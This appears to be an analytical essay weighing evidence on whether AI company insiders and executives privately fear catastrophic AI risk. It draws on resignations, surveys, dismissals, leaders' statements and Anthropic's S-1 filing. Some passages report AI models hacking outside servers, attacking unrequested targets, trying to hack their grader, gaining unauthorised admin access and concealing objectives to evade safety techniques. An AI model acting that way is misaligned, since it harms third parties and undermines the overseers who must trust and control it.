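Axios' reporters had been talking to people inside the companies for much longer. They wrote that the dozens of insiders they had spoken to over several months "sounded increasingly spooked and concerned". The reported increase may be the most useful part, because people who talk to reporters are an unusual group and their level of concern reveals little about everyone else's. If the reporters spoke to roughly the same people throughout, the increase is harder to explain by who chose to talk. Axios didn't say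 how many grew more worried, or how many already were.

Axios also wrote that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat. Its reporters understood the concern to be that the technology kept improving faster than insiders had thought possible and would soon be able to improve itself. Marks's "next few years" and Christiano's "very near term" sound more urgent. Either the two were more worried than the typical source, or the reporters and the researchers had different ideas of what counts as imminent.

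### The New York City Council hearing

Coxon and other former employees testified at the New York City Council hearing on 5 October. He said AI companies "run on a startup mindset: Move fast, break things, fix them later", and added that the loss of control he expected could end in extinction.

His description of the companies had become harsher in four weeks. In September he had told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. Both statements can be true, because he was now describing several companies and had spent most of his career at OpenAI. But by October he was a leading advocate of regulation speaking to politicians, so his earlier, more specific answer is better evidence of what he saw at Anthropic.

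Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the companies' representatives to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". According to Izaguirre, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know and didn't think it mattered "whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%". The representatives also said they were open to some of the council's suggestions.

Dwyer's answer is defensible, since even a 1% chance of catastrophe would justify a great deal of caution. But Hubinger had volunteered a number a month earlier, so an employee of a frontier AI company can give one. The difference may reflect their jobs more than their beliefs. Dwyer was speaking for OpenAI to elected officials who might regulate it, and the next day's headlines would have attributed any figure she gave to the company. Her refusal and the reassuring testimony around it are therefore weak evidence that company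 representatives are calm.

### What surveys of researchers can and can't check

There would be reason to doubt Coxon and Marks's account if most AI researchers told pollsters they were unworried. Over 4,000 AI researchers from more than 90 countries took part in a University College London survey that asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published the results under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

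Tech Brew (2025), covering what appears to be the same survey, quotes the organisers as writing that a "wide range of views" was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom lead AI companies. They also thought the results supported the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning roughly that people are more impressed by a technology the further they are from the work. Marks's observation seems to point the other way, since he finds the most concern among the people closest to the technology. But most AI researchers have never seen an unreleased frontier model, so in that respect a university researcher is further from the technology than an Anthropic manager.

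The UCL question also differs from what Hubinger reported because it measures only which worry comes first. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, the typical estimate that AI Impacts found in 2022, might well name disinformation as her main worry if she is certain that AI is already spreading it. The two surveys are therefore compatible.

By autumn 2026 the mood may have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. How well this represents AI researchers in general depends heavily on who answered. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that pollsters wrote to 1,000 researchers, 200 replied, and 110 of those (55%) wanted to slow or stop. If the other 800 didn't reply because the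 subject didn't interest them, and only a fifth of them would have wanted to slow or stop, the true share would be 27%.

A researcher who doesn't expect extinction might still want AI development to slow down because they worry about hacking or unemployment, or generally feel that nobody has time to think.

#### The nearest thing to a staff survey

These surveys cover AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work at frontier AI companies. No frontier AI company appears to have published an anonymous survey of its own staff about catastrophic risk. The nearest thing is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement from employees of these companies. The version on its website had 1,171 signatories, and later reports said over 1,300 and then about 1,400. The signatories included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

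The signatories agreed that there was "a real risk" of AI developing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. This is better evidence than a few interviews because over a thousand people signed while working in the industry. The signature count gives a minimum number of concerned employees but not the share of all employees who are concerned, since some who agreed won't have signed and others may never have seen the statement.

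Their signatures also don't prove that they want a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention extinction. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague". Marks, who signed it, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter. That may be true of Marks and people he knows, but someone who only wanted governments to have the option of slowing development could have signed the same text.

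### Contracts, shares and the fear of dismissal

Hundreds of employees signed a carefully worded letter, but very few have described particular conversations. Several pressures could explain this, and they don't all bias the testimony in the same direction.

#### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign even though he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released former staff from the promise, except where it had also promised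 not to criticise them.

Former staff had a good deal to criticise. OpenAI had moved a long way from its nonprofit origins, and less than a year after releasing ChatGPT it was worth $90 billion. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* says the change gave many people there "whiplash".

This pressure applied to criticism but not to praise, so it made testimony from former employees too reassuring. The agreement was also secret, so before May 2024, outsiders who took comfort from how few former OpenAI employees had spoken out had no way to know that the company had tried to buy those employees' silence.

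#### Shares that haven't vested

Shares give employees a reason to stay, and usually a reason to avoid saying anything that might lower the share price. An employee who is two months away from a large payment may decide to wait before resigning in protest, and by then another payment will be coming up. These incentives probably make current employees sound calmer than they are. They also delay testimony, so people may describe a company as it was a year or two before they left.

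Coxon is a partial exception because he left before his Anthropic shares vested. But resigning early is easier for a young researcher who several companies want to hire than for someone with a mortgage and a visa that depends on the job.

#### The quiet period before a share offering

American law restricts how a company may promote its shares while it prepares to sell them to the public. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026, so Hubinger and Marks posted their replies during this period. The rules are mainly meant to stop companies from stirring up enthusiasm for their shares, and they don't forbid employees from saying that AI might kill everyone. Lawyers still tend to prefer that staff say as little as possible, because a stray remark could contradict what the company has told investors.

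The risk was real. Within days David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's offering must wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. An employee who read this might have kept quiet to avoid adding to the trouble.

The direction of this bias is not obvious. A post predicting that the models will be safe and profitable is closer to what the law restricts than a pessimistic post is. If employees follow the rules closely, the optimists may stop posting first, and outsiders will hear more alarm than usual.

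#### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

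The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of doing so. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

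Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies said. Companies need to protect secrets, and some safety research describes weaknesses that a hacker could use. But other OpenAI researchers who aren't sure what they may share now have a strong reason to be very cautious, whether or not their three colleagues broke the policies.

Fear of dismissal deters employees from sharing facts more than it deters them from sharing opinions. Steele could say that the industry should slow down without revealing anything confidential. An employee who described a worrying test result, or repeated what an executive had said in a meeting, would be taking a much larger risk. This may partly explain why so much public testimony consists of beliefs and probabilities with few supporting details. Critics reasonably complained that Coxon produced no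 evidence of what executives say in private, but sharing such evidence could get an employee fired or sued.

Some people leave so that they can speak freely. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 for this reason, according to Lichtenberg. If one of the most famous scientists in the field felt that his job limited what he could say, less famous employees probably do too.

### When everyone thinks the others are calm

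People can also stay quiet when no contract or manager stops them from speaking. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think the others don't, so each keeps it private and helps to mislead the rest. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller described a well-known case in 1993, in which Princeton students were uneasy about heavy drinking on campus but believed the average student was comfortable with it.

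Suppose ten engineers on a team at an AI company are all secretly worried. One will say so whatever the others do. Another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who will speak only after the other nine have. The first engineer mentions her worry at lunch, and by evening the other nine have admitted theirs.

If she is replaced by someone just as worried who needs one other person to speak first, nobody speaks. Nine of the ten engineers are the same people and the team is as frightened as before, but each engineer thinks the others are fine.

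This could explain why one resignation led to so many public statements. paddo notes that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a "preference cascade", meaning that people began to state views they already held once they saw others doing it. On this account, Hubinger and the others already held their views before September, when they learned that they could state them publicly.

Pluralistic ignorance is hard to apply to fear of extinction inside the companies. Axios reported that leading AI researchers routinely debate and calculate the risk, and Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood it well. Colleagues who regularly debate the risk can't be very mistaken about each other's views. Pluralistic ignorance is more plausible at OpenAI, if Coxon is right that people there understand the risk less well.

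Employees may also not know how many of their colleagues would support acting on the risk. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote that he had signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate. He didn't say it would help people learn that their colleagues were worried.

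*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a response to this problem. Researchers would promise to walk out if enough others at the leading companies made the same promise, so nobody would have to go first. An indicator would warn them when the number of promises was getting close to the threshold. The proposal starts with a survey, which could be valuable even if the walkout never happened, because researchers would learn how many of their colleagues felt as they did.

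People can also make the opposite mistake. At a company where the head of alignment science publicly puts extinction risk above 10%, an engineer who thinks it is one in a million may keep her doubts to herself because she assumes that all her colleagues are frightened. Ten such engineers on one team could each believe they were the only sceptic. At Anthropic, this mistake seems more likely than the original one.

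### Why outsiders hear more from the alarmed

An employee who resigns because he thinks everyone may die is much more likely to make the news than one who isn't worried. Unworried employees have little reason to announce it, and few people would share a thread about it if they wrote one. Companies do put forward cheerful representatives, but most people discount what they say.

Alarmed employees can also get help publicizing their concerns. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts concerned with AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Coxon had evidently spoken to the newspaper beforehand. This is normal for someone with a message and doesn't make the message less true, but a satisfied employee has no reason to arrange such coverage.

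The attention alarmed employees receive has depended on more than the strength of their evidence. Jan Leike's similar post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's had passed 169 million by 13 September. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had prepared the audience. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, even without new evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is almost no help in judging whether Coxon's warning is true.

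These effects can be large enough to hide what most employees think. Suppose 100 of an AI company's 1,000 employees are alarmed and the other 900 are calm. If one in ten alarmed employees and one in a hundred calm ones say something that reaches the press, outsiders will hear from ten alarmed employees and nine calm ones.

At another company, 900 employees are alarmed and 100 are calm, but the alarmed ones fear for their jobs. One in a hundred of them speaks, compared with one in ten of the calm ones. Outsiders hear from nine alarmed employees and ten calm ones, so the two companies sound almost the same.

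Outsiders can't tell from interviews and resignations which of these better describes Anthropic or OpenAI. Either company could find out in a week through an anonymous survey asking all employees to estimate the risk and to guess the typical colleague's estimate. If either has done so, it hasn't published the answers.

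## How the same leaders speak in public

Anyone can read what AI companies' leaders say in public, but it is harder to compare this with what they say in private. Coxon claims that many executives sound calmer in public, but a leader can also sound more alarmed in public than in private. To find out which is true of a particular leader, we need private and public remarks that they made about the same thing at about the same time.

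In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he emailed Elon Musk to ask whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and didn't mention extinction. Altman sounded more alarmed on his blog than in the email, but Musk was already well known for fearing AI, so Altman had no need to explain the danger to him. People often leave out what they both know, which can make them seem less alarmed in private messages than they are.

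Most other comparisons between private and public statements fail because the statements were made at different times or are about different subjects. Dario Amodei said in a November 2024 interview that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down", but by September 2026 he was calling for AI companies to slow down. If someone leaked a message from that summer in which he wanted a slowdown, it would look damning beside the 2024 interview, even if he had just changed his mind. Demis Hassabis warned in a 2016 email to Musk about the danger of giving AI research away, while the statement he signed in 2023 was about how much priority extinction risk deserves, and a person could hold either view without the other.

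### Public statements before 2025

Altman's public statements about AI risk varied so much in 2023 and 2024 that almost any private remark would differ from at least one of them. In January 2023 he described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". In May he answered a similar question from US senators, under oath, without mentioning extinction, and two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about it. That November he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." The only risk he named in a September 2024 essay was to jobs. When a Fox News interviewer asked him that December about AI making its own decisions and telling humans they were no longer in charge, Altman said things didn't seem to be heading that way.

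Altman's emphasis clearly changed as OpenAI became more valuable, but these statements don't flatly contradict each other. "Lights out" was an answer about the worst case, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can honestly say he doesn't expect it. The exhibits from Musk's lawsuit contain little about catastrophe from the years when Altman sounded calmest, so outsiders can't check what he was saying privately then.

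Amodei's emphasis also changed. On a podcast in October 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. This estimate combined the risks of models going wrong, people or governments misusing them or fighting over them, and society failing to cope. A year later, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he gave no figure and said the industry should measure risks as they came up and get the economic benefits in the meantime.

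Editors can also make a leader sound calmer. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. In a voice-over, the presenter then said this meant control over disinformation and fake images. Pichai may have meant that, but he didn't say it in the exchange that CBS broadcast.

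### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Calls for a slowdown from the top of the industry began before Coxon resigned on 8 September. Two days earlier, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until they had agreed on shared safety standards. Coxon's posts may still have affected when the chief executives joined in.

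Amodei published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his worry about an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its models hacked into the servers of the startup Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow if AI kept improving without safeguards.

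He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He called current models a "gold mine" by comparison, and thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a plausible reason for the difference between his 2024 and 2026 statements, although he could also have been more worried in 2024 than he let on.

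Altman gave an interview to *Fortune* the same weekend. Umoh reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that he acknowledged AI could escape human control, argued for pacing its development and suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action. He also wanted companies to start coordinating on safety before any legislation, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). He wrote on X that pacing didn't mean stopping, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be." Even a one-day delay would meet that standard. Still, Altman was now publicly taking seriously an outcome he had dismissed on Fox News less than two years earlier.

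#### Amodei's reply to Coxon

On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. Jacob Coxon, a former employee, had just accused the company Amodei runs of gambling with people's lives. Coxon had made many claims, and the quotation doesn't show which ones Amodei accepted.

Coxon and Amodei clearly disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". They may also have agreed only partly about the danger, although paddo concludes that they differed only over what to do. Coxon had written about everyone dying by the end of the decade, while Amodei, in giving his reasons for slowing down, described a takeover of the internet. The CNN quotation also did not confirm Coxon's claim that executives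 express fear privately and tone it down for the press.

Another interview from the same day comes closer to confirming it. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying, "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. If he meant that executives privately feared extinction and publicly denied it, he was admitting to the gap that Coxon described. But he might have meant lies about job losses or cyberattacks, or lies told by companies that weren't afraid because they hadn't looked into the risks. Anthropic also competes partly on its reputation for safety, so the accusation hurts its rivals more than it hurts Anthropic.

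#### The United Nations and the November essay

At the United Nations on 23 September, Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to work together on governing AI and warned that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). People who want governments to act have a reason to stress the danger, so these speeches are a likely place for leaders to sound more alarmed than they do in private. But Altman and Amodei may equally have been repeating what they say in private.

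Two months later, Amodei sounded more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risks depend on what people do, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

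Amodei's phrase "very small" does not necessarily mean he had become much less worried since he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." The 25% was an overall estimate, while "very small" applied only if people made the right choices. As an invented example, suppose he thinks there is an even chance that they will, and that the risk is 2% if they do and 48% if they don't. The overall risk is still 25%, so the same belief can sound reassuring or terrifying depending on which figure he gives.

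Amodei (2026) had already combined warnings with reassurance in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described AI's dangers at length but told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way. Quoting only the dangers or only the criticism of doomers could give opposite impressions of his views.

### Hassabis and Musk

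Hassabis has been more consistent in public than Altman, at least on whether the risk exists. He signed the 2023 statement, and in July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the chance of doom was definitely not zero and probably not negligible, but wouldn't put a number on it. His colleague Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said something similar in August 2026. She called the chance of extinction "not zero" and thought anything more precise would be a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). She added that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

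Leaders who say the risk is "not zero" are declining to dismiss it, but their private estimate could be 0.1% or 40%.

The private evidence about Hassabis is old but points the same way. The journalist Cade Metz reports in his book *Genius Makers* that DeepMind's founders refused to sell the company to Facebook without a guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence they built. Mark Zuckerberg balked. The condition could have cost the founders a lot of money, so it is decent evidence that they took the subject seriously in the early 2010s, but it is weak evidence of how frightened Hassabis is now.

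Musk is the clearest case of a leader who said the same thing in public and in private. Metz describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's house in the mid-2010s where Zuckerberg and several Facebook researchers tried to convince Musk that superintelligence was a long way off. Musk repeated the arguments he had been making on television and told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Yet nobody could quite tell whether he meant it or was posturing for some other purpose, so his consistency doesn't show that he was sincere.

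Musk's recent statements are harder to summarise. In early 2025 he told Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of AI annihilating humanity. In 2026 he told *The Economist* that "Money won't matter in 2036", because AI and robots would make everything so cheap. Anyone who believes in a 20% chance of annihilation can also expect abundance in the other 80% of cases, so he may believe both. That September he responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, as did Altman, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

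### Leaders who play down the risk

The heads of some of the largest technology companies have sounded much less worried, but several of their best-known remarks are old and cover less than they seem to.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that people should start by using AI where humans are unquestionably in charge. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer then signed the statement on extinction. In June, Nadella told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He was talking about whether AGI would arrive, and he might have answered differently if asked whether it could escape control.

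Zuckerberg said in 2016 that the fear of AI taking over was "more hysterical" than valid, and compared it to worrying about plane crashes in the 1800s, before anyone had built a plane. His dinner conversation with Musk suggests that he held much the same view in private. He also had a business reason to argue for it. Metz writes that he didn't want lawmakers to think Facebook's work on AI would do harm.

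In April 2024 Zuckerberg said that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the next year was anywhere near posing an existential risk. In a public letter in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He no longer called the fear hysterical, at least in that letter, but he still sounded far calmer than Amodei does.

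Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never once worried about AI and that it was "no different than how microwaves work". But he also told an audience that no AI should learn without a human in the loop. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. A quotation in which Huang calls Coxon's posts "outlandish" circulated widely in September 2026, but paddo couldn't find where he had said it.

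Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped". In December 2023 he thought AI much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Someone could believe that and still put the chance of destruction at 10%, as Hubinger does. Royle also reports Bezos's prediction that millions of people will be living in space by 2045, which implies that he expects humanity to survive at least that long.

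Apart from the dinner at Zuckerberg's house, there is almost no evidence of what these executives say in private. The messages from Microsoft and Meta that came out in Musk's lawsuit were about computing deals and OpenAI's ownership. All four companies make money from AI, or from the chips and data centres it runs on, so a worried executive would have a reason to sound calm. Calm public statements therefore don't show whether an executive is worried. Coxon's claim isn't evidence about these executives either, because he was describing people he had heard while working at OpenAI and Anthropic.

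### What Anthropic told investors

Executives can exaggerate or play down a danger in an interview with little legal risk. They have to be more careful in a Form S-1, which a company files before it first sells shares to the American public. Investors who buy the shares can sue if the form contains a false statement about something important or misleads by omission, and they generally don't need to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

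Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the company discussed concerns that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It thought this particularly likely if people misused, copied or weaponised the systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic acknowledged the concern exists even "within our organization".

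This wording is milder than it first looks. "Catastrophic or existential" covers a wide range of outcomes, and the sentence gives no probability or date. It also describes the danger as a concern people have, whereas Hubinger had stated it outright as something he and his colleagues believe. The acknowledgement about Anthropic itself would be true even if only a handful of employees were worried.

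Before the filing came out, commentators wondered how lawyers would handle the subject. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor". The website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputational harm and legal liability, because the law on risk factors is based on the assumption that nothing worse can happen to investors than losing money. This prediction was mostly right. Anthropic did use the word "existential", but when it warned that its models might develop too quickly for its safety measures to keep up, the consequences it listed were safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and business.

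#### The more specific warnings

The filing is more informative where it describes particular problems. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to get administrator access, changed system settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

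Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Its models write a large share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to make later models safe. Anthropic warned that if something went badly wrong, the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover the damage.

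Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the same document played down the danger "quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing the filing with other companies' disclosures to investors, few of which mention the end of humanity, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what he thinks the danger is and with how people at Anthropic talk elsewhere.

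Anthropic's statements about recursive self-improvement show the difference between audiences most clearly. In September, Amodei told the public that AI companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In October, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in a filing that this was the core of its business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. In November, Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". A company could want to automate much of its research and also support a limit on how far everyone goes without contradicting itself, but someone who had read only the public essays would probably be surprised by the filing.

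### How much a risk factor proves

The threat of lawsuits makes companies more wary of omitting a risk than of including one. If Anthropic hadn't mentioned catastrophic risk and its model then caused a catastrophe, shareholders could have quoted Hubinger's post in court. Nobody would sue over a warning about a catastrophe that never happened. Lawyers therefore tend to include any risk that might matter, whether or not the executives worry about it.

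As an invented example, suppose a company whose leaders really fear extinction has a 95% chance of including such a warning. Another company's leaders think the idea is nonsense, but their head of alignment has just told millions of people that AI might kill everyone, so their lawyers have an 80% chance of including it. The first company is then only about 1.2 times as likely as the second to include the warning. Someone who thought the two kinds of company were equally common should, after seeing the warning, raise the chance that the leaders are frightened from 50% to 54%.

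The length of the risk section shows even less. Mills counted about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400, and few people expect quantum computers to kill anyone. Risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. They take up 38 pages in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Musk's company filed in May, according to its contents page. SpaceX competes with Anthropic in AI, but we can't tell from page counts whether Musk is less afraid of AI than Amodei or his lawyers just write more concisely.

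A filing is also the work of more than one person. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Amodei, the chief executive, and ten people from two outside law firms. It also states that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator, hasn't judged whether the document is accurate or adequate, so its publication doesn't mean officials agree with the warnings.

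Descriptions of events are much better evidence than general warnings. Few lawyers would report four break-ins that hadn't happened just as a precaution, and American courts have let investors sue companies for describing something as a mere possibility when it had already happened. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's models have done worrying things, but weak evidence of how worried its executives are.

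The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported Anthropic's sentence about existential risk on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon and Hubinger posted. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft in June. If that draft already contained the sentence, the company's lawyers weren't just reacting to the publicity. Anyone can check, because American rules make companies publish such drafts before they start marketing their shares.

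### Private and public remarks side by side

The table leaves out the accounts by Coxon and Stuart Russell because neither names the executives who expressed fear, who may or may not include the leaders listed. The table gives private evidence for only four of the eight leaders. That evidence is about ten years older than their latest public statements, and the gap is too long for a fair comparison.

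| Leader | Private evidence | Public statements | Direction of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2015 email asking whether anyone could stop AI | Called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015; said in 2026 that losing control was possible | More alarmed in public in 2015; unknown now |
| Dario Amodei | None known about catastrophe | 25% chance of things going really badly in 2025; called for a slowdown in 2026 | Unknown |
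| Demis Hassabis | 2016 email calling open research dangerous | Signed the 2023 statement; called the risk "not negligible" in substance in 2025 | Unknown |
| Elon Musk | Told Zuckerberg in the mid-2010s that AI was dangerous | Made the same arguments on television; predicted abundance in 2026 | No clear gap in the mid-2010s; unknown now |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Argued against Musk's fears at the same dinner | Called such fears "more hysterical" in 2016; acknowledged new safety concerns in 2025 | No clear gap in the mid-2010s; unknown now |
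| Satya Nadella | None known about catastrophe | Not worried about AGI arriving, 2023 | Unknown |
| Jensen Huang | None known | Never worried about AI, 2023 | Unknown |
| Jeff Bezos | None known | AI much more likely to save humanity than destroy it, 2023 | Unknown |

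## Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Many critics think AI companies warn of extinction because it is good for business. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, puts it bluntly: everyone selling that story "is selling you something". The best versions of the argument, taken together, have four premises:

1. Warnings of catastrophe make AI look powerful, which attracts customers and investors.
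2. They draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing.
3. They lead governments to write rules that favour the companies issuing the warnings.
4. The executives know all this.

The conclusion is that the executives don't mean what they say.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with tobacco companies, which defended themselves by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry, which always played down the risk of accidents. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI executives talk up a future danger, which makes today's harms look small and suggests that only the people who built AI systems can control them.

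### Benefit, motive and belief

The sales-pitch argument conflates three claims: that the warning benefits the company, that the company issues it to get that benefit, and that the speaker doesn't believe it.

Suppose a roofer having lunch at his sister's house notices that her chimney is leaning and tells her it could fall on her children. She pays his firm to fix it. He benefited from the warning, but he believed it and would have given it even if he didn't repair roofs for a living.

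A year earlier he had seen an equally dangerous chimney on a stranger's house and said nothing, because he had plenty of work. When business slowed, he went back and knocked on the door. He was warning the owner for the money, but the chimney was dangerous and he knew it. He would have been lying only if the chimney had been sound and he had invented the danger.

Several of the most careful critics claim only that the warnings are good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls them "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. But Seymour doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith. Jensen Huang of Nvidia goes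 further and has accused other AI leaders of hidden motives, Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

### Does fear sell AI?

In July 2026, Anthropic used the fear of AI catastrophe in a commercial shown during a World Cup quarter-final. A voice asks who will hit the brakes if we need to, and the picture cuts to a cemetery. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reports that the tagline was "There's hope in hard questions" and that Sam Altman wrote that he had thought the ad was satire. Anthropic evidently believed that acknowledging the fear would improve its reputation. Altman's joke suggests that at least one competitor thought it was bad advertising, but this is weak evidence because competitors usually criticize each other's ads.

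The evidence that warnings bring in money is weaker. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, and calls the essay a pitch deck. But a company that is always raising money will often raise some shortly after a warning by coincidence. In a hypothetical case where a company closes a funding round every 180 days, a warning issued on a random day has a 9% chance of being followed by a round within 17 days. If its chief executive issues seven warnings at unrelated times, there is a 50% chance that at least one will be followed by a round that soon.

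Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment boom. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the resulting rush made people worry. Uuk isn't neutral, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but critics haven't produced a comparison that contradicts the paper's conclusion.

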